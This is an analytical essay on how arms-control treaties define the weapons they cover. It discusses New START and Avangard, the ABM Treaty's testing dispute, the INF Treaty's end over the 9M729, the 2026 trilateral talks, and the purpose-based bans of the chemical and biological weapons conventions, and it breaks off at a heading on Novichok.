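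The Avangard force numbered 12 in January 2026, the last full month before New START expired, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Current status* (2026). It was a small part of a Russian arsenal of about 1,530 warheads on 575 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2019, Vaddi cited reports that Russia wanted no more than 60 in total because the materials that protect the glider from heat were so expensive. Avangard last flew in December 2018, a year before it entered service. Russia seems to have called off the test it had planned for September 2026, and Podvig expects another attempt.

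These numbers also limit how much Russia could have gained by cheating. Podvig's estimate allows at most five ordinary warheads under a shroud in place of one glider. If all twelve missiles had carried five, Russia would have had 60 warheads on missiles declared to carry 12 in total. The extra 48 equal about 3 per cent of the treaty's ceiling, and Russia would have had no gliders. With 60 missiles, the excess would have been 240 warheads, or about 15 per cent, which would have been much harder to dismiss.

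Russia also had simpler ways to expand its deployed arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it could do so by up to 60 per cent by loading more warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. But even a small excess could have broken the treaty. In September 2022, the last time Russia released official figures, it declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit on the total. If the rest of that declaration was accurate, two hidden warheads under one cover would have put Russia over the limit.

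### How much credit the definitions deserve

Avangard is better evidence for exact definitions than the armed drones were. The United States and Russia disputed the status of the Predator and the Reaper for eighteen years. Russia agreed that Avangard counted under New START, and the parties did not have to amend the treaty. Vaddi had predicted this from the treaty's text in August 2019. He had also wanted experts from both countries to negotiate how Russia should present the glider to inspectors. Podvig's cover problem shows that the definitions alone could not settle this.

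Russia gave up little by agreeing, however, because it could count the first two Avangards without retiring anything. In September 2019 it had 513 deployed missiles and bombers, against a limit of 700, and 1,426 warheads, against a limit of 1,550. It also wanted to extend New START, and American critics were citing Russia's new weapons as a reason to let the treaty lapse. Gray, who thought that agreements follow political relations, could argue that Russia accepted the obvious reading because it served Russian interests.

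His theory has more trouble explaining why Russia accepted limits on Avangard and on Sarmat, a new ICBM, but not on Kinzhal, Burevestnik or Poseidon, although the Americans were complaining about those weapons too. Russia agreed to count only the two weapons that used ICBMs, and argued that the others fell outside the treaty's categories and would require an amendment. Political interest can explain why Russia wanted to make a concession, but the treaty's definitions better explain which concession it made.

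Another reason the treaty covered Avangard was that Russia had chosen to reuse an old missile. Tracy warned in 2020 that the same glider could fall outside the limits if Russia put it on a new rocket. Russia's plans reduced that risk, since it intended to put later gliders on Sarmat, which would itself be an ICBM. American plans were closer to a rocket used only for gliders, since in 2010 the United States expected to launch its gliders on the Minotaur IV, which was not one of its ICBMs. If both programmes had succeeded, New START would have counted the Russian glider but not the American one, even if the two had flown the same distance along the same kind of path. The negotiators could have prevented this by counting long-range land-based missiles whether or not they followed a ballistic trajectory, but in 2010 the United States wanted its gliders left out.

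## Clauses written for weapons that did not yet exist

New START's definitions covered Avangard because Russia put it on an old missile. The negotiators wrote a separate clause, Article V, for weapons that would fit none of the definitions. The precedent was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to provide for missile defences that nobody had built yet. Both treaties sent questions about new weapons to a consultative commission, but their clauses had opposite effects if the commission could not agree.

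### "Other physical principles"

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. Article III limited each country's defences against long-range missiles to two small areas, later reduced to one. Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

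The two delegations also initialled seven agreed statements, which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Statement D concerned future ABM systems "based on other physical principles", with components that could replace the missiles, launchers or radars of 1972. A laser that burned through a warhead would be an example. If either side created such a system, specific limits on it would be "subject to discussion" in the treaty's commission and to agreement under the article on amendments. The stated aim was to ensure that both sides kept their promise not to deploy ABM systems except as Article III allowed.

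It did not mention testing, an omission that became important after March 1983, when Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, including lasers and other weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the testing and development of defences based on new physical concepts and ruled out only their deployment. McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Reagan that this reading "came to light" when officials searched the treaty for the limits on SDI research.

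The two camps disagreed about less than the uproar that followed might suggest. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, lists their points of agreement. Both thought that the treaty allowed laboratory research on lasers and tests of a fixed, ground-based laser at an agreed range, but banned tests of interceptor missiles in orbit and the deployment of lasers anywhere. They disagreed over whether the United States could develop and test a laser, or another new kind of weapon, in space or on some other mobile platform. The traditional or "narrow" reading prohibited this, while the administration's "broad" reading allowed it.

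### How one sentence supported both readings

On the narrow reading, Article II defines an ABM system as anything that counters strategic missiles, so a laser in orbit is one and Article V bans testing it. Harbour argues that the article's list of missiles, launchers and radars only describes what such systems consisted of in 1972, because the word "currently" would otherwise have no function. Statement D supports her argument because it applies the term "ABM systems" to things based on other principles. On this reading, the statement did not need to mention testing because Article V already covered it.

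Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read Article II as covering only systems made of the three listed components. On that reading, Article V did not apply to lasers, and the treaty's only rule about them was Statement D, which restricted their deployment but not their testing.

The best argument for Sofaer's reading is in a study by the Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which McConnell (1987), in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, put into the Senate's record. The staff argued that if Article II covered future systems, Article III already banned their deployment, and the negotiators had no reason to write Statement D. They also pointed to a paragraph of Article V on launchers that reload rapidly, which makes no sense for a laser because a laser can fire continuously.

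Harbour replies that Statement D ensured that new kinds of fixed, land-based systems would also need negotiated limits. But she also holds that Articles II and III together already ruled out their deployment, which partly concedes that the statement was redundant. A better answer is that negotiators often repeat themselves for safety. The statement's opening words, about ensuring that both sides fulfilled an existing obligation, suggest they did so here. The narrow reading is stronger on the text alone.

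The history of the talks supports the other side more. Paul Nitze, who had been one of the treaty's American negotiators, was an adviser to Reagan by 1985. In *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, written the day after the broadcast, he called the legal question ambiguous. The Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems in 1972, he wrote, but the Soviet side had resisted and only reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment. Both governments also agreed that "create" could include research, development and testing, so a clause that applied once a system was "created" might presuppose that somebody had already tested it. According to the Republican staff, the Soviet delegation accepted "currently consisting of" only after the Americans assured it that they would settle the issue of future systems elsewhere in the treaty.

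If that account is right, the ambiguity helped the two sides reach agreement. The United States got words it could read as a ban on testing, and the Soviet Union avoided a sentence that plainly imposed one. The State Department's summary of the treaty leaves the same ambiguity. It lists a ban on developing, testing and deploying space-based systems, then a separate ban on deploying systems with new types of components, without explaining how the two bans relate.

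Nitze also saw a drawback in the broad reading. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Moscow argued that Agreed Statement F gave an unqualified exemption to radars for tracking objects in space. To answer that, Washington had to read Statement F in light of the whole treaty, which it could not easily do while reading Statement D by itself.

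### Nunn's rebuttal and the end of the dispute

Reagan tried to end the argument within days. His White House directive of 11 October, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), called the broad reading "fully justified" but the issue "moot", because engineers had already designed the programme to fit the narrow reading. Secretary of State George Shultz announced the same position three days later.

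But the broad reading could still be used later, and Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, set out to refute it. In March 1987 he published a long report on the negotiations, the Senate's approval of the treaty in 1972 and the two countries' conduct since. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans* describes his conclusion that the narrow reading was correct and that every administration since 1972 had followed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*, Sofaer admitted that his review of the Senate's proceedings had been "incomplete", and Nunn admitted that Sofaer had found "some ambiguities" in the negotiating record.

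Sofaer replied that May with a 300-page study. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, he still held that the treaty did not clearly prohibit the tests, and also said that the Senate had been misled about the treaty's meaning before ratification. The second claim alarmed senators more than anything about lasers, because it implied that the treaty they approved might differ from the one that bound the president.

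A senator who had questioned both men wrote in The New York Review of Books in February 1988 that their use of the secret negotiating record had "resolved nothing". Most of the record was memoranda that American negotiators wrote from memory, hours or days after a conversation, and that the Soviet side never saw. He thought only the drafts that the two delegations had exchanged were good evidence of what both had meant. This limits Article 32 of the Vienna Convention in practice, because the preparatory work here was mostly one side's notes.

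Congress settled the matter by refusing to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading. In October 1987 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have written that reading into law, despite Reagan's objections (Reagan Library, 1987). The restriction affected experiments. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained to colleagues that Delta 181, a test planned as an interception, had been "redesigned to miss", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. By December the administration had stopped trying to win acceptance for the broad reading and was asking Congress to approve tests one at a time, as Shultz explained in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Switching Tactics on ABM Pact, Shultz Says*.

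The dispute made the Senate more careful with the next treaty. In May 1988 it attached a condition to the INF Treaty barring later presidents from reinterpreting the treaty against the testimony of administration witnesses. It also sought the exchange of notes about missiles carrying future kinds of weapon. When Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on rules for defences against shorter-range missiles in 1997, they again used the phrase "other physical principles", but this time they promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" such components in space, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). Adding "develop" and "test" to the 1972 wording would have prevented the dispute, if the Soviet Union had been willing to accept them.

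### What Article V of New START required

New START's clause was weaker. Under Article V, a party that believed a new kind of strategic offensive arm was emerging had "the right to raise the question" in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The treaty did not define "new kind" or provide a test for when a weapon was "emerging".

The other party had to take part in the discussion. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis, which the Senate received in 2010, a country deploying a disputed weapon had to try to resolve the issue in the commission but could keep deploying it in the meantime. The clause did not require the owner to exhibit the weapon, report how many it had or count any toward the limits. The commission could act only if both sides agreed.

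Even a willing commission might have lacked the power to bring new kinds of weapons under the treaty, because Article XV barred it from changing substantive obligations. That supports Russia's position that weapons outside the existing categories needed an amendment, but it also means that Article V could lead to little more than a recommendation.

### The American exemption of 2010

The United States had its own reason to want a weak clause, since it did not want Russia to bring American conventional gliders under the treaty as a new kind of arm. American negotiators told Russian negotiators that the United States would not regard future non-nuclear systems of strategic range as new kinds if they met none of the treaty's existing definitions. The Senate included the same understanding in its resolution of ratification.

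According to Vaddi, American officials told the Senate that year that a weapon would be a new kind of strategic offensive arm only if it was armed with nuclear weapons, had strategic range and did not already count under the treaty. The first condition excluded the American gliders.

Russia did not accept this, and the treaty's text gave its position some support. Article V refers to strategic offensive arms without using the word "nuclear", and the warhead limit covered conventional warheads too. In the preamble, both governments also recognised that conventionally armed long-range missiles affect strategic stability. A glider that could destroy a Russian missile silo with a conventional warhead would worry Moscow for much the same reason as a nuclear one.

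The practical argument for the American reading was that a treaty meant to reduce nuclear forces becomes much harder to administer if it covers every conventional weapon that can cross an ocean. But the reading was unilateral, stated by the United States to its own legislature and to the other party, which disagreed. The two governments ratified the treaty without settling the point.

### Three Russian weapons outside the definitions

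Three of the weapons Putin unveiled in 2018 fell outside New START's definitions. The table applies the American test of 2010 to them. Kinzhal appears twice because the result depends on which aircraft carries it.

| Weapon | Why the existing categories miss it | Nuclear-armed? | Strategic range? | New kind under the American test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal on a MiG-31 interceptor | The aircraft's range is about 1,250 km, and a heavy bomber needs more than 8,000 km | It can be | No | No |
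| Kinzhal on a Backfire bomber | The current bomber's range is nearly 7,000 km | It can be | Disputable | Disputable |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | It travels under water, so it is not a ballistic missile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | It flies on wings and takes off from the ground, so it is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber's weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

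Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from the air, but New START covered only ballistic missiles launched from land or submarines. A bomber of any range also counted as heavy if it carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and Kinzhal is not a cruise missile. Kinzhal would have been banned under the earlier START I treaty, which prohibited the production, testing and deployment of air-launched ballistic missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. New START's negotiators left that ban out.

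Vaddi's case for treating Kinzhal and the Backfire together as a new kind depended on adding the missile's range of up to 3,000 kilometres to the bomber's. The total is well over 8,000 kilometres, enough to reach the United States, but only if the bomber does not return. A Backfire that keeps enough fuel to return can carry the missile about 3,500 kilometres, for a combined range of roughly 6,500. Russia could have used the lower figure in the commission to argue that the pair lacked strategic range, and the treaty had no rule for adding a missile's range to an aircraft's.

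Burevestnik also shows how a range limit can exempt the most capable weapon. While it lasted, the INF Treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles with a range of 5,000 kilometres. Burevestnik's reactor gives it a far longer range, above the treaty's upper limit. New START had no category for ground-launched cruise missiles.

Russia offered to discuss the three weapons under Article V but maintained that the treaty did not cover them. New START's protocol already contained a format for notices about new kinds of arms, which would have suited Vaddi's idea of regular notifications, and neither side would have had to concede that a weapon counted under the treaty.

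Vaddi also wanted the United States to announce that it would treat the Backfire as a heavy bomber if Russia tested Kinzhal on it. Such a statement could not have bound Russia, and the ABM Treaty is a discouraging precedent. In 1972 the American delegation declared that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could be grounds for leaving the treaty. No such agreement followed in those five years, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another 25.

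Vaddi thought Poseidon and Burevestnik were too far from deployment to matter to New START. American intelligence officials did not expect Poseidon before 2027, and an explosion during work believed to be connected with Burevestnik had killed seven people days before he wrote. His assessment nearly proved wrong. In October 2025 Russia announced that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, and a few days later that Poseidon had run on its own reactor after launch from a submarine. On 1 November Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry Poseidon. The treaty expired three months later, and neither weapon is known to have entered service by then.

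Kinzhal was in use much earlier. Russia has fired it at Ukraine since March 2022, with conventional warheads and mostly from MiG-31s. The war has borne out Vaddi's view that the MiG-31 version is a regional weapon.

By the time of the 2025 tests, the United States had nowhere to raise the question, because the commission had stopped meeting after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Article V had no provision for a party that stayed away.

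### Did the two governments change places?

Russia and the United States took positions that suited their interests, as they had over gliders. After 2018 Russia had the unusual weapons, and American officials complained that the treaty did not cover them.

Their legal positions changed less. The United States had only claimed an exemption for non-nuclear weapons, so it could ask for limits on Poseidon and Burevestnik without contradicting what it had told the Senate. Kinzhal was more awkward because it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the 2010 criterion did not specify how to classify such a missile. Russia could also claim consistency, since it had defended the right to raise new weapons in the commission and was now offering to discuss its own.

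Russia changed only its emphasis. In 2010 it objected when the United States declared in advance that a class of future weapons would stay outside the treaty. In 2019 it stressed that its own new weapons were outside the treaty and that only an amendment, which would have needed Russian consent, could bring them in. Article V committed both governments to so little that neither had to abandon its reading of the clause when its interests reversed.

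### Who gains from a deadlock

Agreed Statement D was badly drafted on testing, but on deployment it did more than require talks. Supporters of both readings accepted that neither country could deploy a laser defence until the two had agreed on limits for it. If the talks failed, the ban stayed, so the country with the new weapon had a reason to negotiate. The Republican staff saw one possible loophole. The Soviet Union might claim that it could deploy a fixed land-based system after discussing it, even without American consent.

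If discussions under Article V failed, the weapon remained unlimited, so Russia could attend every meeting about Poseidon and keep building it. The clause could still be useful if both governments wanted a bargain, because it gave them a place and a procedure for negotiating. It could not make them want one, which supports Gray's view that agreements follow political relations.

Statement D was well designed, but it never forced a government to give up a finished weapon, because neither side had a laser defence ready to deploy before the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The statement also suited a treaty whose purpose was to keep missile defences scarce. New START, by contrast, allowed each side hundreds of missiles and the freedom to modernise them. A rule that froze every new weapon until the other side consented would have given Moscow a veto over American gliders, and the United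 States would not have signed a treaty that contained it.

The negotiators could have chosen something between the two, such as a rule that a disputed weapon of intercontinental range counts as one warhead until the commission decides otherwise. Russia would have lost little by counting a handful of Poseidons this way, and American inspectors would have gained a reason to see them. But in 2010 the rule would have applied first to American gliders, so the United States had the most to lose from a strong clause, and its government had told the Senate it would not accept one.

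## Did disputes over definitions bring the treaties down?

The INF Treaty ended in 2019 and New START in 2026, after years of argument over which weapons each one covered. According to Colin Gray's theory, those arguments were a symptom of bad relations between the two governments, and the record mostly supports this. Neither treaty ended because one side gained a decisive advantage from a weapon that the definitions missed. But an exemption in the INF Treaty made one suspected violation harder to detect, and each government used compliance disputes to blame the other for the treaty's end.

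### The missile at the centre of the INF dispute

In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had broken the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. It did not name the missile or publish its evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the tests had begun in 2008, and American officials first raised them with Moscow in May 2013. Russia replied that it had investigated the matter and considered the case closed. In November 2016 the two sides discussed the dispute in the Special Verification Commission, which had not met since 2000, and made no progress. Russia appears to have deployed the missile the following month.

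In late 2017 the United States identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged its existence but insisted it was legal. A second meeting of the commission also failed. On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Washington gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, both governments suspended their participation that day, and the treaty ended six months later, on 2 August.

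The two governments disagreed about whether the missile could fly 500 kilometres, not about what the treaty banned. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and had then flown it shorter distances from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look legal by itself, but Coats said that together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

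If Coats was right, the treaty's definitions already covered the 9M729, because they based a cruise missile's range on its fuel, not on how far its owner flew it in tests. But his claim was hard to prove. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's canister and said the 9M729 was longer than a similar, permitted missile only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American officials stayed away. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said an inspection could not confirm how far the missile would fly.

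The wording did affect how long the Americans took to reach their finding, because the treaty allowed naval and air-launched cruise missiles to be tested from fixed launchers on land. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, told Congress in 2015 that American officials saw the early tests but did not know until later in the series that the missile was meant for ground launch. Without that exemption, the first long flight from land would have been a violation.

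### Russia's counter-charges

Russia made three charges of its own, which its Foreign Ministry listed in May 2019. The oldest, from 1999, concerned the rockets that the United States launches as targets for its missile defences. One, the Hera, used modified motors from retired long-range missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. The ministry said the United States often flew such targets without trying to destroy them, and was therefore testing them as weapons.

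The United States answered that the treaty allowed old booster stages to be used for research and that its targets had never carried warheads. This is the better argument, because the ban applied only to weapon-delivery vehicles. Russia could have replied that, under the State Department's own reading, a missile counted as one if it carried a simulated warhead, and that a target built to imitate an incoming missile comes close to doing so.

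The second charge, from 2001, was about armed drones, where the treaty's text could be read two ways in good faith. The third, from 2014, was about Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of the US Navy's missile-defence system. It uses the Mk-41 launcher, which on ships can fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that the United States was putting a Tomahawk launcher on land by installing the system in Romania.

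The Congressional Research Service calls the treaty's definitions here "somewhat circular", since a ground-launched missile is one fired from a ground launcher, and the launcher is defined by the missile it fires. It concludes that a Mk-41 on land was legal unless it launched a cruise missile from there. The United States added that the Romanian version lacked the software and fire-control equipment to launch one. But the treaty did not require that version to look any different from one that could, so Russia had to take the American assurance on trust.

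Russia's concern looks more reasonable in hindsight. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) explains that the US Army's ground-based Typhon system uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks. This shows that engineers could adapt the launcher for land, but not that anyone had adapted the ones in Romania.

Inspections might have settled this dispute without changing the treaty's wording. In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to demonstrate the 9M729's range if the United States would show that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Putin proposed a similar exchange of inspections in October 2020, after the treaty had ended, and the United States said before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine that it was willing to discuss such measures.

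### Reasons to leave that no definition could remove

The Mk-41 launchers in Romania cannot be the reason Russia built the 9M729, because Coats dated the start of the missile's development to the mid-2000s and the Romanian site became operational only in 2016. Russia's complaints about targets and drones were older, but it had tolerated both for years.

Russia also had reasons to want such missiles that were unrelated to American compliance. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy intermediate-range missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles. The United States supported the idea, but no other country joined. In 2018 Trump cited China's growing missile force, as well as the Russian violation, as a reason to leave.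 China had never been a party to the treaty, so no definition in it could have bound China.

Even with perfect definitions of drones, targets and launchers, Russia would still have wanted the 9M729 and the United States would still have wanted missiles to match China's. The best argument that wording mattered concerns the 500-kilometre threshold. Inspectors cannot tell how far a missile will fly by measuring its length. If the treaty had banned ground-launched cruise missiles of every range, Russia's admission in 2017 that the 9M729 existed would have been enough to establish a violation.

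But a rule that was easier to check would mainly have exposed the violation sooner. Washington had been confident of its finding for more than three years when it named the missile, and Russia had still not returned to compliance, so the treaty would probably have ended anyway, perhaps earlier.

### Gaps as pretexts

Supporters of careful drafting can reply that a gap may matter even if it does not cause a withdrawal. A government that already wants to leave can cite the gap as a respectable reason, and so lose less support among its allies and its own public. Both sides in the INF dispute came under this suspicion. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the American accusation a "far-fetched and provocative pretext" for a withdrawal that Washington had planned long before. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Russia may have used the Romanian site as an excuse to prepare its own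 deployment.

Russia's behaviour suggests that leaving the treaty openly did have drawbacks. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, and Russia could have cited its neighbours' missiles. Instead, according to the United States, it stayed in and built the missile secretly.

There is less evidence that gaps in the definitions made it politically easier to leave the treaty. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment". By December the allies had fully endorsed the American finding because they accepted that Russia had broken a clear rule, and their endorsement made it easier for Washington to leave. NATO still held Russia solely responsible for the treaty's end despite Russia's counter-charges, though these may have persuaded audiences elsewhere.

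Russia kept using the treaty's definitions after the treaty ended. In 2019 Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. TASS reported that on 4 August 2025 the Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this moratorium. The ministry cited Typhon's appearance at exercises in the Philippines and Australia.

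It also noted that the US Army had tested a new missile from HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, to a range of more than 499 kilometres. It argued that the old treaty's type rule would therefore have made every HIMARS a banned launcher. Three days earlier, Putin had said that Russia was mass-producing the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile first fired at Ukraine the previous November. That sequence supports the pretext argument better than anything from the years when the treaty was in force.

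### New START outlived its gaps

American critics cited the Russian weapons that New START did not cover as a reason not to extend the treaty beyond February 2021, and the Trump administration wanted a broader deal that would include China. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and within two weeks agreed with Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years allowed, without changing any definitions. The United States now accepted the gaps because its new president wanted to keep the treaty.

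Russia, too, disputed how weapons were counted. The United States had stopped counting 56 missile launchers on submarines and 41 B-52H bombers, which it said it had converted so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Russia said it could not verify the conversions. It also objected that the United States left out four silos as "training launchers", a category that in Russia's view the treaty did not allow for silos. The United States declared a total of exactly 800, the treaty's limit, so counting the four silos alone would have put it over. Russia's Foreign Ministry warned in May 2019 that the problem affected the prospects for extending the treaty, but less than two years later Russia agreed to an extension.

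Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He blamed Western support for Ukraine, including support for Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases that the United States was asking to inspect. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had never resumed. Russia objected to American policy and to the inspections, rather than to the treaty's definitions. It said it would still observe the numerical limits, which make sense only with those definitions.

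The treaty's single permitted extension ran out on 5 February 2026. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, criticises Trump in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) for not trying to negotiate a successor. Putin had offered to keep respecting the central limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement. Trump turned this down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China.

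A definition that covered all of Russia's new weapons might have made Putin's offer more attractive in Washington by removing one of American sceptics' main complaints. But it would not have met Trump's central demand, which was about China, or brought back inspectors, who had not visited a base for almost six years.

The treaties' duration clauses probably mattered more than their definitions. The INF Treaty had no end date, so the United States had to give notice of withdrawal and defend its decision to its allies for months. New START had a fixed end date, so a president who did not want to keep it could let it expire.

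### Three endings, one pair of rivals

Two treaties are a poor test of a general theory, especially when the same two governments signed both. Relations between Washington and Moscow collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and many of the public disputes about compliance came in the same years. We therefore can't test whether friendlier governments or clearer texts would have saved the treaties.

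The ABM Treaty ended in a third way. The United States wanted a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty clearly prohibited, so it withdrew in 2002. The old dispute over testing lasers played little part.

These cases show that a treaty can end even when its definitions have no gaps, and that one with serious gaps can last for years if both governments want it. They cannot show how often good definitions prevent disputes, because prevented disputes are rarely recorded and all three treaties ended. A fairer test would also include agreements that survived a period of hostility. Wording can still matter, since New START's definitions helped to determine which of Russia's new weapons Russia would count under the treaty.

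### Arms talks at the end of 2026

Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Ryabkov said the meeting might become a starting point but there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries, as quoted in RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

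China has little incentive to accept a cap. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. China has long refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks at Shenzhen, which may mean China is softening its position. However, Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

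The three governments also disagree about what an agreement should cover. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who once ran the Defence Ministry's treaty office, called New START "a very good treaty" in an interview for *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026). He wants Britain, France, India and Pakistan to join any new treaty that includes China. Russia and China have jointly condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence system, and Gottemoeller expects them to raise it in any negotiation. Ryabkov said it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

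One such subject, AI in nuclear arsenals, may already be under discussion. Eight days before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict it. The Arms Control Association's account of the joint statement mentions no such commitment. Gottemoeller has suggested that the leaders begin with a broad framework committing them to pursue disarmament talks, without ceilings or a timetable. Talks could then start before the three governments agreed which weapons to count.

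## Whether bans defined by purpose keep up with chemistry and biology

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention define the weapons they ban by purpose and set no numerical limits, so their members never had to agree on how to count weapons. These definitions cover new poisons from the start, but finding such a poison and proving what its owner intended it for is harder than banning it.

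### Type, quantity and purpose

Article II(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts all "toxic chemicals and their precursors" (the ingredients used to make them) as weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

A lawyer assessing an unfamiliar chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention would first ask whether it is toxic, meaning that its "chemical action on life processes" can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The definition applies regardless of the chemical's origin or how it was made, so it covers a molecule first synthesized next year as well as chlorine.

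Next comes the purpose. The convention permits four kinds:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

The liquid fuel of Russia's SS-19 missile, for example, is highly poisonous, but the missile burns it for thrust, which is a permitted military use.

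The last step compares the stated purpose with what the owner has. For example, a defence laboratory might make a new nerve agent and say it is testing gas masks. Protection is a permitted purpose, and a mask has to work against real agents, so the type of chemical fits the claim. A few grams would also fit, but five tonnes would not. If the laboratory had said it was developing a metal-cleaning solvent, even a few grams would look wrong, because nobody needs a nerve agent for that.

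Article I of the biological convention works in much the same way. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the parties promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" certain biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production". The ban covers types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", where "prophylactic" means preventing disease. A second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

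Under the chemical convention, whether a material is banned depends on what its owner intends to do with it, while under the biological one it depends on whether the owner can justify having it. A vaccine maker can justify a few vials of anthrax, but a government cannot justify several tonnes, whatever its stated intentions.

Quantity is a weaker guide in biology, however, because living agents reproduce. A laboratory could grow a large stock from a small legal sample, so an inspector learns less from finding that it has very little. Toxins are an exception. The United Nations' legal introduction to the convention notes that these poisons, which living things produce or chemists synthesise, cannot multiply.

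### Why the chemical convention also needs lists

The general-purpose criterion determines whether a stock of chemicals is legal, but inspectors also need a way to choose which of the world's many chemical plants to visit. The convention therefore has three lists, called schedules, which *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, and the ingredients for making them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could be used as weapons but also have small-scale peaceful uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses widely.

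The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals. A country that makes them for a permitted purpose must tell the OPCW where it does so, accept inspections and declare each year's planned work in advance. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year in total for research or medicine are exempt.

The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the annex text in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). A chemical can therefore be a weapon without being listed, and a listed chemical is legal if its owner has it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that suits that purpose.

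The convention also covers some factories that make unlisted chemicals. Its definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes any plant that makes a chemical that can be used as a weapon, if the country has no permitted use for more than one tonne of it a year. A secret factory for an unlisted nerve agent would meet that definition if it could make at least a tonne a year. But the convention could be enforced against the factory only if its owner declared it or someone else found it.

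### The Novichok agents

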